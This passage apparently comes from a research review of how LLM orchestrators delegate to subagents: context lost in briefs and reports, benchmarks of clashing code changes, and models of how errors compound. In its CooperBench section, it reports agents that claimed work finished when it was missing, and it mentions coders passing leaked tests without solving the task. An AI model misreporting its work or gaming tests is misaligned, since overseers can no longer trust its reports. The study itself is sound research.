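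More than half of the gap comes from a single task, checking suppliers' invoices, where two of the three split builds broke the required response format. The audit found no hand-off losses on that task, so the kind of loss it measured can't explain that part of the gap. The gap also reversed when the instructions didn't ask for testing and improvement. Opus 5 then scored 55.7% with split work and 51.7% without it, using about the same number of tokens in both harnesses. For this model, the results don't show that delegation consistently lowers scores.

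### Tests of the briefs alone

An orchestrator in AppSci-Bench has to interview, plan, delegate and test, so its score depends on many things besides its briefs. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested only the briefs, without running the subagents.

Each of the 110 scenarios describes a team of two to six roles and lists 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model has to give each role only the information it needs for its job. In one scenario, a theorist and a coder work on a mathematical problem, each has a reviewer, and a dispatcher decides whose turn it is. The rules for judging the theory should go to the theory reviewer, not the theorist. The theorist, the coder and both reviewers have to report any difficulties at the end of a turn, but the dispatcher only receives those reports, so it doesn't need that instruction. Every scenario also includes a distractor,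 such as a tip on formatting prompts, which may help the model write the briefs but is useless to the subagents.

The model does each scenario in two ways, by assigning the numbered pieces to roles and by writing the actual prompts. A response passes only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else. A script checks the written prompts for the words and phrases that distinguish each piece from the others. The script agreed with human labellers in 712 of 716 cases, although it can penalize a good paraphrase.

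The 33 models passed 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 was far ahead at 62.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra at 42.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 35.7%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 32.0% and Claude Fable 5 at 31.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong coding model, passed only 13.9% of the time, and Sun and colleagues conclude that writing briefs is a separate skill from coding.

These pass rates are a poor measure of lost context, because a response also fails if it includes too much. Four of the models appear in both benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison. The first three columns of figures are for the written prompts.

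| Model | Prompts passed | Share of needed information included | Share of included information that belonged there | Lost the field name in AppSci-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.0% | 94.2% | 93.3% | 4 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 92.8% | 99.0% | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.5% | 91.7% | 95.6% | 6 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 84.4% | 95.8% | 7 of 18 |

GPT-5.5 passed almost seven times as often as Opus 4.8 because it included almost nothing irrelevant, even though it left out slightly more of what the subagents needed. The losses in AppSci-Bench follow the share of needed information rather than the pass rate, but four models are too few to be sure of the pattern.

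The harm from including too much context depends on the job. An orchestrator that copied everything into every prompt would lose no context but would score zero on this benchmark, even though Yan of Cognition recommended something close to this in 2025. Extra information can still do harm, because a coder that receives the private tests meant for a reviewer can write code that passes them without solving the problem.

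The most direct evidence of lost context is that models left out background information that several roles share. When assigning pieces of information to roles, they omitted this background for an average of 12% to 39% of working roles and 17% to 45% of reviewers, depending on how the team was organized. Models also gave roles an average of 2.2 pieces per scenario that they didn't need, about 0.7 of which were the distractor. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 0.5 and 0.02.

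Another common mistake was confusing which role owned which file. In one team, planners wrote PLAN.md and coders wrote SOLUTION.md, with very similar instructions for each file. Models sent those instructions to the wrong roles at rates of 24% and 27%. Some prompts also put the instruction to read a file inside that file, where an agent would see it only after opening the file.

Knowing what a role needs and writing it down were partly separate abilities. GPT-5.4 assigned the pieces correctly 25.5% of the time but wrote correct prompts only 2.3% of the time, while GPT-5.5 was better at writing the prompts than at assigning the pieces. Three small models did not pass more often when they first used an unscored scratchpad to list what each subagent needed. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.5 passed 63.3% of 30 scenarios at medium effort and 53.3% at both low and high effort.

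PerspectiveGap is easier than real delegation in one respect, because it gives the model the relevant facts in a short, numbered list, whereas a real orchestrator may have to find them in a long conversation. But a real subagent can sometimes recover a missing fact by reading the project's files. The researchers didn't run the subagents, so they couldn't tell which omissions would have spoiled the work.

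### The handoff tax and the cost of a long context

Keeping the whole job with one agent avoids these losses, but its context keeps growing. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically for tasks done as a chain of steps. When the job is split, each agent does some of the steps and writes a summary for the next, so the model fits agents that work one after another better than subagents that work in parallel.

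If a step fails with probability ε, its log-loss is g = −ln(1 − ε). Log-losses add across steps, so if their total is G, the chance that every step succeeds is e^(−G). When the log-loss is small, it nearly equals the chance of failure, so a log-loss of 0.02 means a failure rate of about 2%.

The chance of failure depends on c, the number of tokens in the agent's context, and b, the number of tokens it may spend on the step. The log-loss of a step is therefore written g(c, b). Anchan and Sen define the handoff tax, h, as the harm that a summary does by leaving out information:

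h = G_M − G_H + Σ [g(c₀ + |H| + ki, b) − g(c₀ + s + ki, b)], summed from i = 1 to m

- M is the summary, and s is its length in tokens.
- H is the full record of the earlier work, and |H| is its length in tokens.
- m is the number of steps the next agent does, and i counts them.
- G_M is the total log-loss over those steps if the agent starts from the summary, and G_H is the total if it starts from the full record.
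- c₀ is the length of the task description, and k is the number of tokens that each step adds to the context.

The difference G_M − G_H measures how much worse the agent does with the summary than with the full record. This understates the harm from missing information, because the full record also gives the agent a longer context, which makes it less reliable. The sum corrects for this by adding an estimate of how much the extra length lowers the agent's performance.

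The handoff tax trades off against the attention tax, which is the extra log-loss a single agent incurs because its context has grown. At step t, the attention tax equals g(c₀ + kt, b) − g(c₀ + s + k, b), which compares the single agent with a new one that has just received a summary. Splitting the work helps when the total attention tax it avoids exceeds the total handoff tax it incurs.

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that goes through a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description is 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary is 300. They set the log-loss of a step with c tokens of context at 0.002 + 0.000005c and the handoff tax at 0.02. A single agent's log-loss is then 0.009 on the first transaction and 0.087 on the fortieth. If a new agent takes over after every transaction, the log-loss on each one after the first is 0.0105 for the step plus 0.02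 for the hand-off, or 0.0305 in total.

With ten transactions, splitting the work increases total losses from 0.18 to 0.2835 and lowers the chance of success from 84% to 75%. With forty, it reduces total losses from 1.92 to 1.1985 and raises the chance of success from 15% to 30%. The break-even point is 22 transactions. The single agent loses more per step from the twelfth transaction on, but its smaller losses on the early steps offset this for another ten.

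On a long task, the best number of steps per agent is roughly √(2h/(λk)), where λ is the log-loss that each extra token of context adds. Here λ is 0.000005 and the best number is about 4.5 steps, so handing off after every transaction is too frequent. The table gives the chance of success for three ways of organizing the work. In the last row, the log-loss stays at 0.009 however long the context gets.

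| Task | One agent | New agent every five transactions | New agent every transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 transactions | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| 40 transactions | 15% | 49% | 30% |
| 40 transactions, no harm from a long context | 70% | 61% | 32% |

If a long context doesn't hurt performance, the single agent always performs better, because every hand-off does some harm without any benefit. This fits the single agent's good results in the earlier comparison on multi-hop questions.

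Anchan and Sen chose plausible numbers for this example rather than measuring them. They also assume that steps fail independently, that one failed step ruins the task, that a longer context never makes an agent more reliable, and that every hand-off carries the same penalty. The break-even point follows mathematically from those assumptions.

They then measured both taxes with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on ledgers where some transactions referred to earlier ones only by an ID. An agent could process these transactions only if the earlier amount was in its context. To estimate the handoff tax, they had the model process twelve transactions and then the next five twice, once from the full record and once from a note.

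Excluding one type of transaction that carried earlier errors forward, the model failed on 5.2% of steps with the full record and 2.0% with the note. It did better with the note because the note was much shorter. After the correction for length, the estimated tax was 0.036 per hand-off, including a small allowance for notes with the wrong balance. The 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the experiment doesn't establish that the notes lost anything useful.

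One reason may be that the researchers told the model exactly what to put in a note: the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. No transaction referred back more than twelve steps, so a complete note contained everything the next agent needed. An orchestrator that briefs a subagent on an unfamiliar task has no such list, and the AppSci-Bench losses came from that kind of brief.

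The harm from growing contexts was much clearer. The single agent failed on 2.7% of steps when its context was below 2,000 tokens and on about 71% when it was above 36,000. On 100 ledgers of each length, it got the final balance right on 49 with 20 transactions, 4 with 50 and none with 100. Switching to a new agent every five transactions raised these counts to 64, 18 and 10. The split system generated twice as many tokens as the single agent on the shortest ledgers, mainly to write notes, but about the same number on the longest. Anchan and Sen had predicted that splitting would do better at all three lengths. They put the break-even point at about ten transactions, fewer than in any ledger they tested.

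Unlike *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, the experiment can't separate the effect of a long context from that of a long chain of steps, because both grew together. In a smaller test, Anchan and Sen changed only the context length, by padding arithmetic problems with up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The rate of wrong answers stayed at about 5%, but the share of responses without the requested answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. Length alone seems to have made the model less likely to follow an instruction without making it worse at arithmetic.

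### What gets lost on the way back

Most of the experimental evidence on lost context, including that from AppSci-Bench and PerspectiveGap, concerns the brief that the delegating model sends. The evidence on the reports it gets back comes mainly from one study of web search, a count from a single harness, and some artificial tasks.

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, gave four models questions that each required several unrelated facts, such as the release years of five books. In the single-agent version, one agent searched the web itself. In the split version, an orchestrator without web access asked subagents for individual facts and received only their final answers. Splitting made little difference for facts from before the models' training data ended. For newer facts, single agents were right 75% of the time, compared with 64% to 66% for the split versions.

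Subagents may contribute to this gap by not reporting blocked pages to the orchestrator. When a website refused access, the single agent got 73% of the affected facts right, while the split versions got 52% to 54%. A single agent has the error in its context and can try another source, but an orchestrator has to rely on the subagent to mention it. The search limits may also have helped the single agent recover. Each subagent could make only two searches per assignment, while a single agent with five books could divide ten searches among them as it liked.

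Stojanovska and colleagues then instructed the subagents to report any pages they couldn't open. On questions about economic growth in 2025, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 43% to 51% when delegation was optional and from 35% to 44% when it was compulsory, but GPT-5 scored 89% as a single agent. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell by eight or nine points. If unreported errors were the main problem, the instruction should have closed much more of the gap.

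A return report can also leave out evidence that the brief was wrong. GPT-5, acting as orchestrator, was asked to date a list of titles and told a subagent that *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel, was a film. The subagent's searches returned the novel three times, but it guessed 1913, and the orchestrator used that date in its final answer. The orchestrator could have corrected its mistake if the report had mentioned the novel.

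Subagents sometimes report nothing. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied a system that splits the diagnosis of computer faults among several subagents. Passing on findings was voluntary, and 98 of 554 subagents (18%) passed on nothing. The system treated this as "nothing found", which may have been correct in some cases. Some of the 98 may instead have run out of turns, since about half of all the subagents stopped at their step limit. The count therefore doesn't show how many findings were lost.

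A correct report can still leave out what the orchestrator needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of two agents checking whether a customer received the right connector. One knows which of two types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent can only report a 50% chance that they match. Both reports are correct, but the orchestrator can't tell from them whether the connectors match. It could if each agent instead reported the type it knew.

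In their experiment on similar order checks, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the underlying specifications gave 60. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a similar result on a benchmark of assistant tasks. Subagents in that study reported their progress, any request for a change of plan, and the supporting evidence. Leaving out any of these lowered the success rate, and leaving out the evidence lowered it most.

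Passing on the facts doesn't guarantee that the receiver uses them. Chu and Shen sent one model a compressed table of 1,024 entries, and it looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. With more room to reason, it got all 25 right from the same table. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) describes a case with GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, in which one agent stated as a critical security constraint that software had to come from an approved private registry. The agent that combined the reports received this rule but left it out of its deployment plan, so the rule wasn't lost in the hand-off.

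Reports that pass through several agents may lose more. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had chains of eight agents play small text games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. After eight rounds, the chain did about as well as a single agent with a full memory after four. New agents that received the complete record did just as well as the single agent, so changing agents wasn't the problem.

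Most of the loss arose because agents based each note on the previous one. When the writer could read the record of all earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes then contained 47% of the rules, up from 24%. Some rules become clear only after several games, so an agent that has seen one game and a short note may not have enough evidence to work them out. Liu tested successors, not orchestrators, but an orchestrator that summarizes its subagents' summaries for a manager could lose information in the same way.

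## Experiments on parts that do not fit together

Even a perfect brief can't include a decision that nobody has made yet, such as the date format in the library program. In 2026, several research groups built coding tasks to study the resulting integration failures.

### Lists against dictionaries

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, March 2026) split 51 small Python classes between pairs of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4. A class combines stored data with the functions that use it, called methods. The two agents wrote alternate methods and couldn't communicate, but they had to store the data in the same way because all the methods used it.

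To make clashes likely, Chacón Sartori told one agent to store data as lists and the other to store it as dictionaries, where each entry has a key such as a student's name. Code written for a dictionary usually crashes when it gets a list. A script pasted the two agents' methods into one class, without repairing anything, and ran the class's tests. For comparison, a single agent wrote the same classes with no instruction about lists or dictionaries.

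Each class had four descriptions, each with less detail than the one before. The scores are the average percentage of tests passed.

| What the description contained | Single agent | Two agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanations that name the data structures, with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30.4 points |
| The same explanations without the examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 34.8 points |
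| Short explanations that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% | 29.5 points |
| Only the names and parameters of the methods | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31.3 points |

The single agent's score and the pairs' score both fell by about 33 points from the fullest description to the barest, so the gap between them stayed near 30. Because scores were lower with the barest description, the same gap was a larger relative loss: the pairs kept about two thirds of the single agent's score with the fullest description but less than half with the barest. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, showed a similar pattern, with gaps of 25.5 to 38.8 points.

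The pairs lost 15.2 points when the worked examples were removed, but only 6.5 when the data structures' names were removed between the second and third rows, the step Chacón Sartori regards as critical. With Haiku 4.5 the difference was larger, at 24.4 points against 4.9. An example of a student's record shows every field and how the fields are nested, which the word "dictionary" doesn't. An orchestrator that needs two parts to match may therefore benefit from putting the same sample record in both briefs.

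The comparison in the table isn't quite fair, because the single agent could also see the constructor, the code that creates the empty list or dictionary, while the pairs saw a blank in its place. Chacón Sartori ran a second experiment on 50 classes to find out how much this mattered. These scores are averages over all four levels of detail.

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
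| Single agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Hiding the constructor from a single agent lowered its score by 11 points, which Chacón Sartori attributes to missing information. Splitting the work between two agents that could both see the constructor lowered the score by 16 points, which is the loss from coordination. These losses add up to 27 points, but pairs that could not see the constructor scored 31 points below a single agent that could. The other four points arise because hiding the constructor lowered the pairs' score more than the single agent's.

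### How much of the cost would remain in practice

Chacón Sartori concludes that the coordination cost is persistent, since neither full descriptions nor a visible constructor removed it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agents in every pair still had their opposite instructions. An agent might see a constructor that creates a dictionary and be told to leave it unchanged, while its standing instructions are to use lists. The single agent had no such conflict. It also ran at the least random setting, whereas the pairs ran at a more random one that Chacón Sartori chose to bring out disagreements.

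The 16 points therefore combine the effects of splitting the work, contradictory instructions and more random output. Running two agents without the list and dictionary instructions, or a single agent with one of them, would have helped to separate these causes, but the experiment included neither. Chacón Sartori argues that the imposed preferences stand in for real differences between agents, such as prompts inherited from other projects. That is a fair reason to use them to show that clashes can happen. But subagents that share a model and a harness probably behave more alike, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

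Pasting the methods together also gave the pairs no chance to fix mismatches. A real orchestrator can read both parts and change them, and Chacón Sartori tested something close to this on 53 classes. Pairs of agents wrote their methods from the least detailed descriptions, and a merging agent then received both drafts. In some runs it also received a conflict report from a script that compared the structure of the two drafts and flagged fields that one agent had made a list and the other a dictionary.

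| What the merging agent received besides the drafts | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Bare description | 52.7% |
| Bare description and conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full description | 88.9% |
| Full description and conflict report | 82.3% |

With the full description, the merging agent did as well as a single agent that wrote the class from scratch (88.3%). The conflict reports didn't help, since knowing that two agents disagree about a data structure is of little use to an agent that can't tell which is right.

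But the merging agent may have solved the task again from scratch. With the bare description, too, it scored close to the 55.8% that a single agent got from the same level of detail in the main experiment. Both results were about what one would expect if the merging agent had ignored the drafts. These classes are short enough for a model to rewrite one in a single answer, but an orchestrator that rewrote thousands of lines of its subagents' code would lose the benefit of delegating.

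When the drafts were pasted together without a merging agent, the resulting code passed 0% of the tests, compared with 24.6% for the same procedure in the main experiment. The paper's worked example, a class for student grades called AssessmentSystem, suggests a possible reason. Both drafts name the class "Unknown", and the method for adding a student takes an ID and a name instead of the name, grade and major that the description lists. Tests written for AssessmentSystem would probably fail on this code even if both agents had used dictionaries. If many of the drafts had such faults, they were of little use to the merging agent.

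The script that wrote the conflict reports may still be useful as a warning, though less than its headline precision of 97% implies. With the least detailed descriptions, 29 of the 30 classes it flagged failed most of their tests. But 43 of all 51 classes failed, so picking classes at random would have been right 84% of the time. With the most detailed descriptions, only 10 of the 23 flagged classes failed.

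### Requests that collide

The clashes in the ParallACT benchmark (November 2026) come from the tasks themselves, not from opposing habits given to the agents. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built it to study companies where many developers send their own agents to work on the same code, so most of its conditions have no orchestrator. Only one closely resembles delegation to subagents.

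Each of the 155 tasks pairs two requests for changes to a real project. The first comes from an existing benchmark, and the researchers or GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the second. In the 85 contradictory pairs, the obvious ways to meet the two requests make incompatible changes to the same code, although a careful programmer can satisfy both. One pair concerns a function that checks whether a name is valid in Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The first request is to reject reserved words and non-English letters, which means replacing the body of the function. The second is to add an option for accepting dotted names such as "foo.bar", and an agent that knows only about this request will add the option to the old body.

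In the 70 complementary pairs, one part needs something that the other produces. In a pair from the security scanner Vuls, one agent has to recognize a type of network switch and output an identifier for it. The other agent has to read that identifier to work out which software the switch runs.

Mediratta and colleagues kept a contradictory pair only if the mechanically merged code from two correct solutions failed the tests, and a complementary pair only if passing the tests required both solutions. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 85 pairs, 50 contradictory and 35 complementary, and three open-weight models on all 155 pairs, each in both Claude Code and Codex. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the final code met both requests, with the open-weight results averaged.

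| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| An orchestrator that must delegate both requests | 58 | 77 | 46 | 59 |
| One agent after the other in the same files | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
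| Two agents at once, each told that the other exists | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| Two agents at once, exchanging plans by message | 22 | 71 | 27 | 64 |
| Two agents at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |

Poor work on the individual parts does not explain the fall from 62% to 16% on contradictory pairs. When Opus 4.8 agents worked unaware of each other, the first agent's part passed its own tests 68% of the time and the second's passed 92%. If those successes were independent and the parts always fitted together, about 63% of the pairs would have succeeded, almost the same as the single agent's 62%.

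In another condition, Mediratta and colleagues let each agent run the hidden tests for its own request while it worked. Each part passed its own tests in 98% of cases, but only 38% of the combined programs met both requests. A single agent with both sets of tests met both requests in 98% of cases. So subagents whose parts almost always pass their own tests can still produce a broken program if each one checks only its own part.

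In 53% of the failures among complementary pairs, Git merged the two parts without a conflict, but a name, a function's parameters or the shape of some data did not match between them, as with the date formats in the library program. Contradictory pairs more often produced a merge conflict, which at least makes the problem visible.

The merging in these experiments was fairly weak. Mediratta and colleagues tried pasting the changes together, running an ordinary Git merge, and using a very small language model trained to resolve conflicts. They counted a success if any of the three worked. The small model received only the conflicting lines and a few lines around them, not the two requests. An orchestrator with access to both requests could probably repair some of the programs they counted as failures.

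### When one orchestrator sees both requests

In the condition closest to ordinary delegation, one agent received both requests and had to give each to a separate subagent. It couldn't edit files, but it chose what to put in the briefs and whether to run the subagents at the same time or one after the other. Opus 4.8 solved 58% of the contradictory pairs and 77% of the complementary ones. Those scores are slightly below the single agent's, but there were so few pairs that the differences could easily be due to chance. Delegating cost 1.58 times as much as using one agent on contradictory pairs and 1.18 times as much on complementary ones.

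The open-weight models lost 14 and 13 points when they had to delegate, and the pattern across six combinations of model and harness is too consistent to be chance. They still did far better on contradictory pairs than two agents unaware of each other. Most of the large drop in ParallACT therefore comes from neither agent knowing both requests, whereas an orchestrator normally knows both.

It's less clear how the orchestrator avoided the clashes. It might have warned each subagent about the other's request, or only run the second subagent after the first had finished. Opus 4.8 scored 54% and 77% when two agents worked in turn without an orchestrator, so running the subagents in turn could account for nearly all of the benefit. Forcing the orchestrator to start both subagents at once would show how much its briefs contributed. With open-weight models, the orchestrator did worse than two agents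 working in turn, perhaps because it ran its subagents in parallel or left something important out of their briefs.

Working in turn helps because the second agent can read the first agent's code and build on it. In the Ansible pair, the second agent found the new version of the function and added the dotted-name option to it. Giving both agents a second turn didn't reliably improve the results, and it raised the cost on contradictory pairs from 1.18 to 1.88 times that of a single agent.

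The second agent doesn't always preserve the first agent's work. Mediratta and colleagues counted a hand-off as an overwrite if the new agent deleted at least half the lines the previous one had just added. This happened in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs and 5% on complementary ones. After an overwrite, the first agent's request was satisfied in 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise.

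In an experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, overwrites doubled, from 15% to 30% of hand-offs, when agents could see the history of earlier edits. The researchers had expected a decrease. In the traces, agents without the history sometimes treated the existing code as normal behavior and extended it. Agents with the history often compared the earlier edits with their own request, took them for a failed attempt at it, and replaced them. This result counts only partly against Yan's 2025 advice to share the complete record between agents, because the edit history didn't include the earlier agent's request, and without it the edits may well have looked like mistakes.

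### Why messages helped so little

Mediratta and colleagues tested several ways for agents working at the same time to settle their differences by exchanging messages. The method that worked best for Opus 4.8 gave each agent a private inbox and told it to compare plans with the other agent at set points. With this method, the agents solved 32% of contradictory pairs and 77% of complementary ones. A single agent solved 62% of the contradictory pairs, and the two agents cost 2.2 times as much on those pairs.

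Part of the trouble was timing. Most agents sent a message before they edited anything, but they checked for incoming messages mainly at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. By the time an agent read an objection to one of its choices, it may have already built a good deal on that choice.

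Agreeing on a design didn't guarantee success either. In 59% of runs on contradictory pairs, the agents reached a concrete agreement, for example about a function's parameters, but 61% of those runs still produced a merge conflict. In some runs, both agents wrote the code for a correct design they had agreed on. Git can't automatically merge two versions of a function that use different variable names or quotation marks on the same lines, even if the versions do the same thing.

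More often, the agents needed to agree on who would write the shared code. When each could read the other's request, they assigned an owner to the contested code in 85% of conversations about contradictory pairs. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. Overall, Opus 4.8 solved 56% of the contradictory pairs, close to its score as a single agent.

The other request may not explain all of this improvement, because the prompt differed in two more ways. It told the agents that their changes would be merged and that the merged result had to satisfy both requests, which the ordinary messaging prompts didn't mention. It also gave them a command for waiting up to 90 seconds for a reply. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew, so some of these successes were the work of a single agent.

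Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did warn the agents about merging in *CooperBench*, an earlier benchmark, but messages still didn't raise the success rate. In each of the 652 tasks, two agents must add different features to the same version of an open-source library. The features are compatible, and the researchers wrote a joint solution to prove it, but in 77% of tasks the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, and the two can message each other at any time.

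GPT-5 completed both features in 315 tasks when one agent did all the work, but in 183 when two agents had one feature each. Claude Sonnet 4.5's count fell from 307 to 168, and MiniMax M2's from 236 to 91. Adjusting for difficulty, Khatua and colleagues estimate that pairs kept 59% of single-agent performance across five models. In a test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

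Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, which reduced merge conflicts. With messages, the share of GPT-5's tasks that succeeded with an ordinary Git merge rose from 13.9% to 20.4%. When that merge failed, the benchmark tried keeping both versions of the conflicting lines and then used the same kind of small merging model as ParallACT. After those steps, GPT-5's success rate was 27.9% with or without messages. The messages seem to have mainly prevented conflicts that the software could have resolved anyway.

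Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement about where to edit from agreement about what the code should do. In one failed run, the agents carefully divided the lines of a file between them but never discussed which parameter values their code should use. A message like "I'll edit lines 100 to 104" can prevent overlapping edits without describing the code that will go there.

The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the cause. In 42% of them, an agent had heard the other's plan but carried on as if the other's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported it finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. The agents worked on separate copies, so the partner had no way to verify the claim. In the other 26%, communication broke down, for example because an agent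 didn't answer a direct question.

CooperBench tested models from 2025, and agents' messages have improved since then. Khatua and colleagues reported vague and inaccurate messages, whereas 88% of Opus 4.8's conversations about contradictory pairs in ParallACT dealt with the code that the agents had to share. The agents still had difficulty acting on what they discussed.

### How often do parts clash in ordinary work?

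The researchers chose the tasks in ParallACT and CooperBench because the parts were likely to clash, so the failure rates on those tasks don't show how common clashes are. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) looked for clashes in real software history as well as in tasks they constructed. Their benchmark, STALE, came out in September 2026.

They were interested in clashes that Git doesn't detect. In their opening example, one agent speeds up a price service by keeping copies of prices it has already looked up, and makes the existing update function delete the old copy whenever a price changes. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone and the two merge cleanly, but the new function doesn't delete the old copies, so a customer may see a price of 100 after it has changed to 80 in the database.

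For the historical part, Xia and colleagues took changes that developers had already accepted into Django, a Python framework for building websites. They found 417 pairs of changes that edited at least one file in common and could start from the same version of the code. Agents did the two tasks in each pair separately, and the researchers merged the results. They counted a test as interference only if it passed with each agent's change alone and failed with both together. Interference occurred in one of 834 runs.

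The first analysis found many more cases of interference, but most were grading errors. It tested each agent's change only on that agent's own task, but tested the merged code on both tasks. If one agent's change broke the other task's tests on its own, the failure first appeared after the merge and looked like a clash between the two changes. Running the same tests in every condition removed nearly all the apparent interference.

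The constructed tasks gave nearly the opposite result. Xia and colleagues took 12 helper functions from Django and wrote scripts that renamed them, added a required argument or changed what they returned. They then asked an agent that couldn't see the change to write code that called the helper. GPT-5.5's code merged cleanly but was incompatible with the scripted change in 105 of 108 runs (97%).

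A rate of one in 834 probably understates the problem. Developers review changes before accepting them, and a developer who knows about a colleague's work will often write a compatible change or ask for one. The agents' task descriptions came from this process, so many potential clashes had probably disappeared before the experiment began. The researchers also excluded pairs whose original changes caused a textual conflict, about 36% of the candidates in a typical batch. Some of the remaining runs may have had no chance of showing a clash, because two changes to the same file may be unrelated and interference counted only if both agents completed their own tasks.

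The 97% failure rate overstates the problem because the script always broke a helper that the task required, and the agent didn't know about the change. Failure was almost certain unless the agent happened to avoid the altered part. The result shows that a capable model has no special protection against outdated information, but it doesn't measure how often two subagents would be working from it.

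Telling the agent about the other change prevented most of these failures. With a short message giving the helper's new name, argument or return type, 89 of the 108 runs (82%) succeeded. Messages worked better here than in ParallACT or CooperBench, but the task was also much easier. The message was accurate, arrived before the agent started, and described a finished change. Two subagents working at the same time can usually describe only unfinished changes and plans.

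Conflicts that Git can detect are much more common in public projects. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, replayed merges for 107,026 pull requests written by coding agents and found a conflict in 27.7%. They included only unmerged requests, which are the most likely to have problems. The full collection contains 932,791 requests, so the 29,609 conflicts they found would amount to about 3% if no others had conflicted. The true share is higher. Larger changes conflicted more often. The rate was about 10% for changes of around two lines and nearly 30% for changes of around 25 lines.

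Those requests could also have conflicted with changes people made. Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, looked specifically at pairs of agent-written requests that were open at the same time in the same project, and replayed 747 merges. When the two requests came from different products, 41.7% of the pairs had a textual conflict, significantly more than when they came from the same product. Neither study covers clashes like the outdated price, and separate pull requests don't usually come from subagents with a common orchestrator.

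The best evidence about real orchestrators comes from the commercial coding agents, where Li and colleagues found only five missing interface contracts, though this may be an undercount. In the longest runs by Lyu and colleagues, two of 30 multi-agent runs and none of 38 single-agent runs ended with a program that couldn't be built. Even if the setup made no difference, both failures would occur in the multi-agent group about one time in five.

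Single agents in those runs also broke connections between parts of their own programs. Lyu and colleagues traced many sudden losses of passing tests to edits in code that every input goes through. Such edits caused 15 of the 22 breakages they could explain in multi-agent runs and 15 of the 27 in single-agent runs. In the multi-agent cases, the agent had almost always run checks after the edit, but only on inputs the edit didn't affect. In one attempt to rebuild a compiler for the programming language Solidity, the orchestrator added a rule that rejected any text string followed by a line break. Every line that imports another file contains such a string. The orchestrator then ran 27 checks, but they all used one-line programs and missed the fault.

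## How errors spread and how they are traced

In the Solidity run, one bad rule broke every program that imported another file, and 27 checks missed it. How often such faults ruin a whole job depends on how many parts have to be right and how many errors the checks catch. If 20 subtasks must all succeed and each does so 95% of the time, the job succeeds about 36% of the time. If a checker catches and repairs four in five errors, that rises to about 82%.

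### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Both figures come from the same formula for the chance that the whole job succeeds:

P = (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

Here n is the number of subtasks, p is the chance that a subtask goes wrong, and d is the share of errors that the checker catches and repairs. Without a checker, d is zero and P is 0.95²⁰. When d is 0.8, each subtask's failure rate falls from 5% to 1%, and P is 0.99²⁰.

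*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses the same kind of model to compare systems with and without an orchestrator that checks for errors. The model assumes that errors in different subtasks are independent, that one surviving error ruins the result, and that the checker catches a fixed share of errors.

Subagents' errors probably aren't independent, because subagents often run on the same model and start from briefs that one orchestrator wrote. Suppose a false statement in the plan ruins all 20 subtasks together in 5% of runs, and nothing else goes wrong. Each subtask fails 5% of the time, but the whole job succeeds 95% of the time. If the failures were independent, it would succeed only about 36% of the time. That estimate can therefore be far too pessimistic when subagents share mistakes.

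The 82% can also be too high, because a checker may share the mistake. A reviewer that had only the fines subagent's brief would approve the library program that bills an 80-year-old. If two fifths of the errors come from briefs that the checker also relies on, and it catches none of those but four in five of the rest, 2.6% of subtasks fail instead of 1%. The job then succeeds about 59% of the time.

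Better models may not stop errors from spreading. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reach near-total agreement and correct almost no errors, while small models stay more independent. It suggests that a more capable model argues more persuasively for its answer, so the other agents defer to it more readily.

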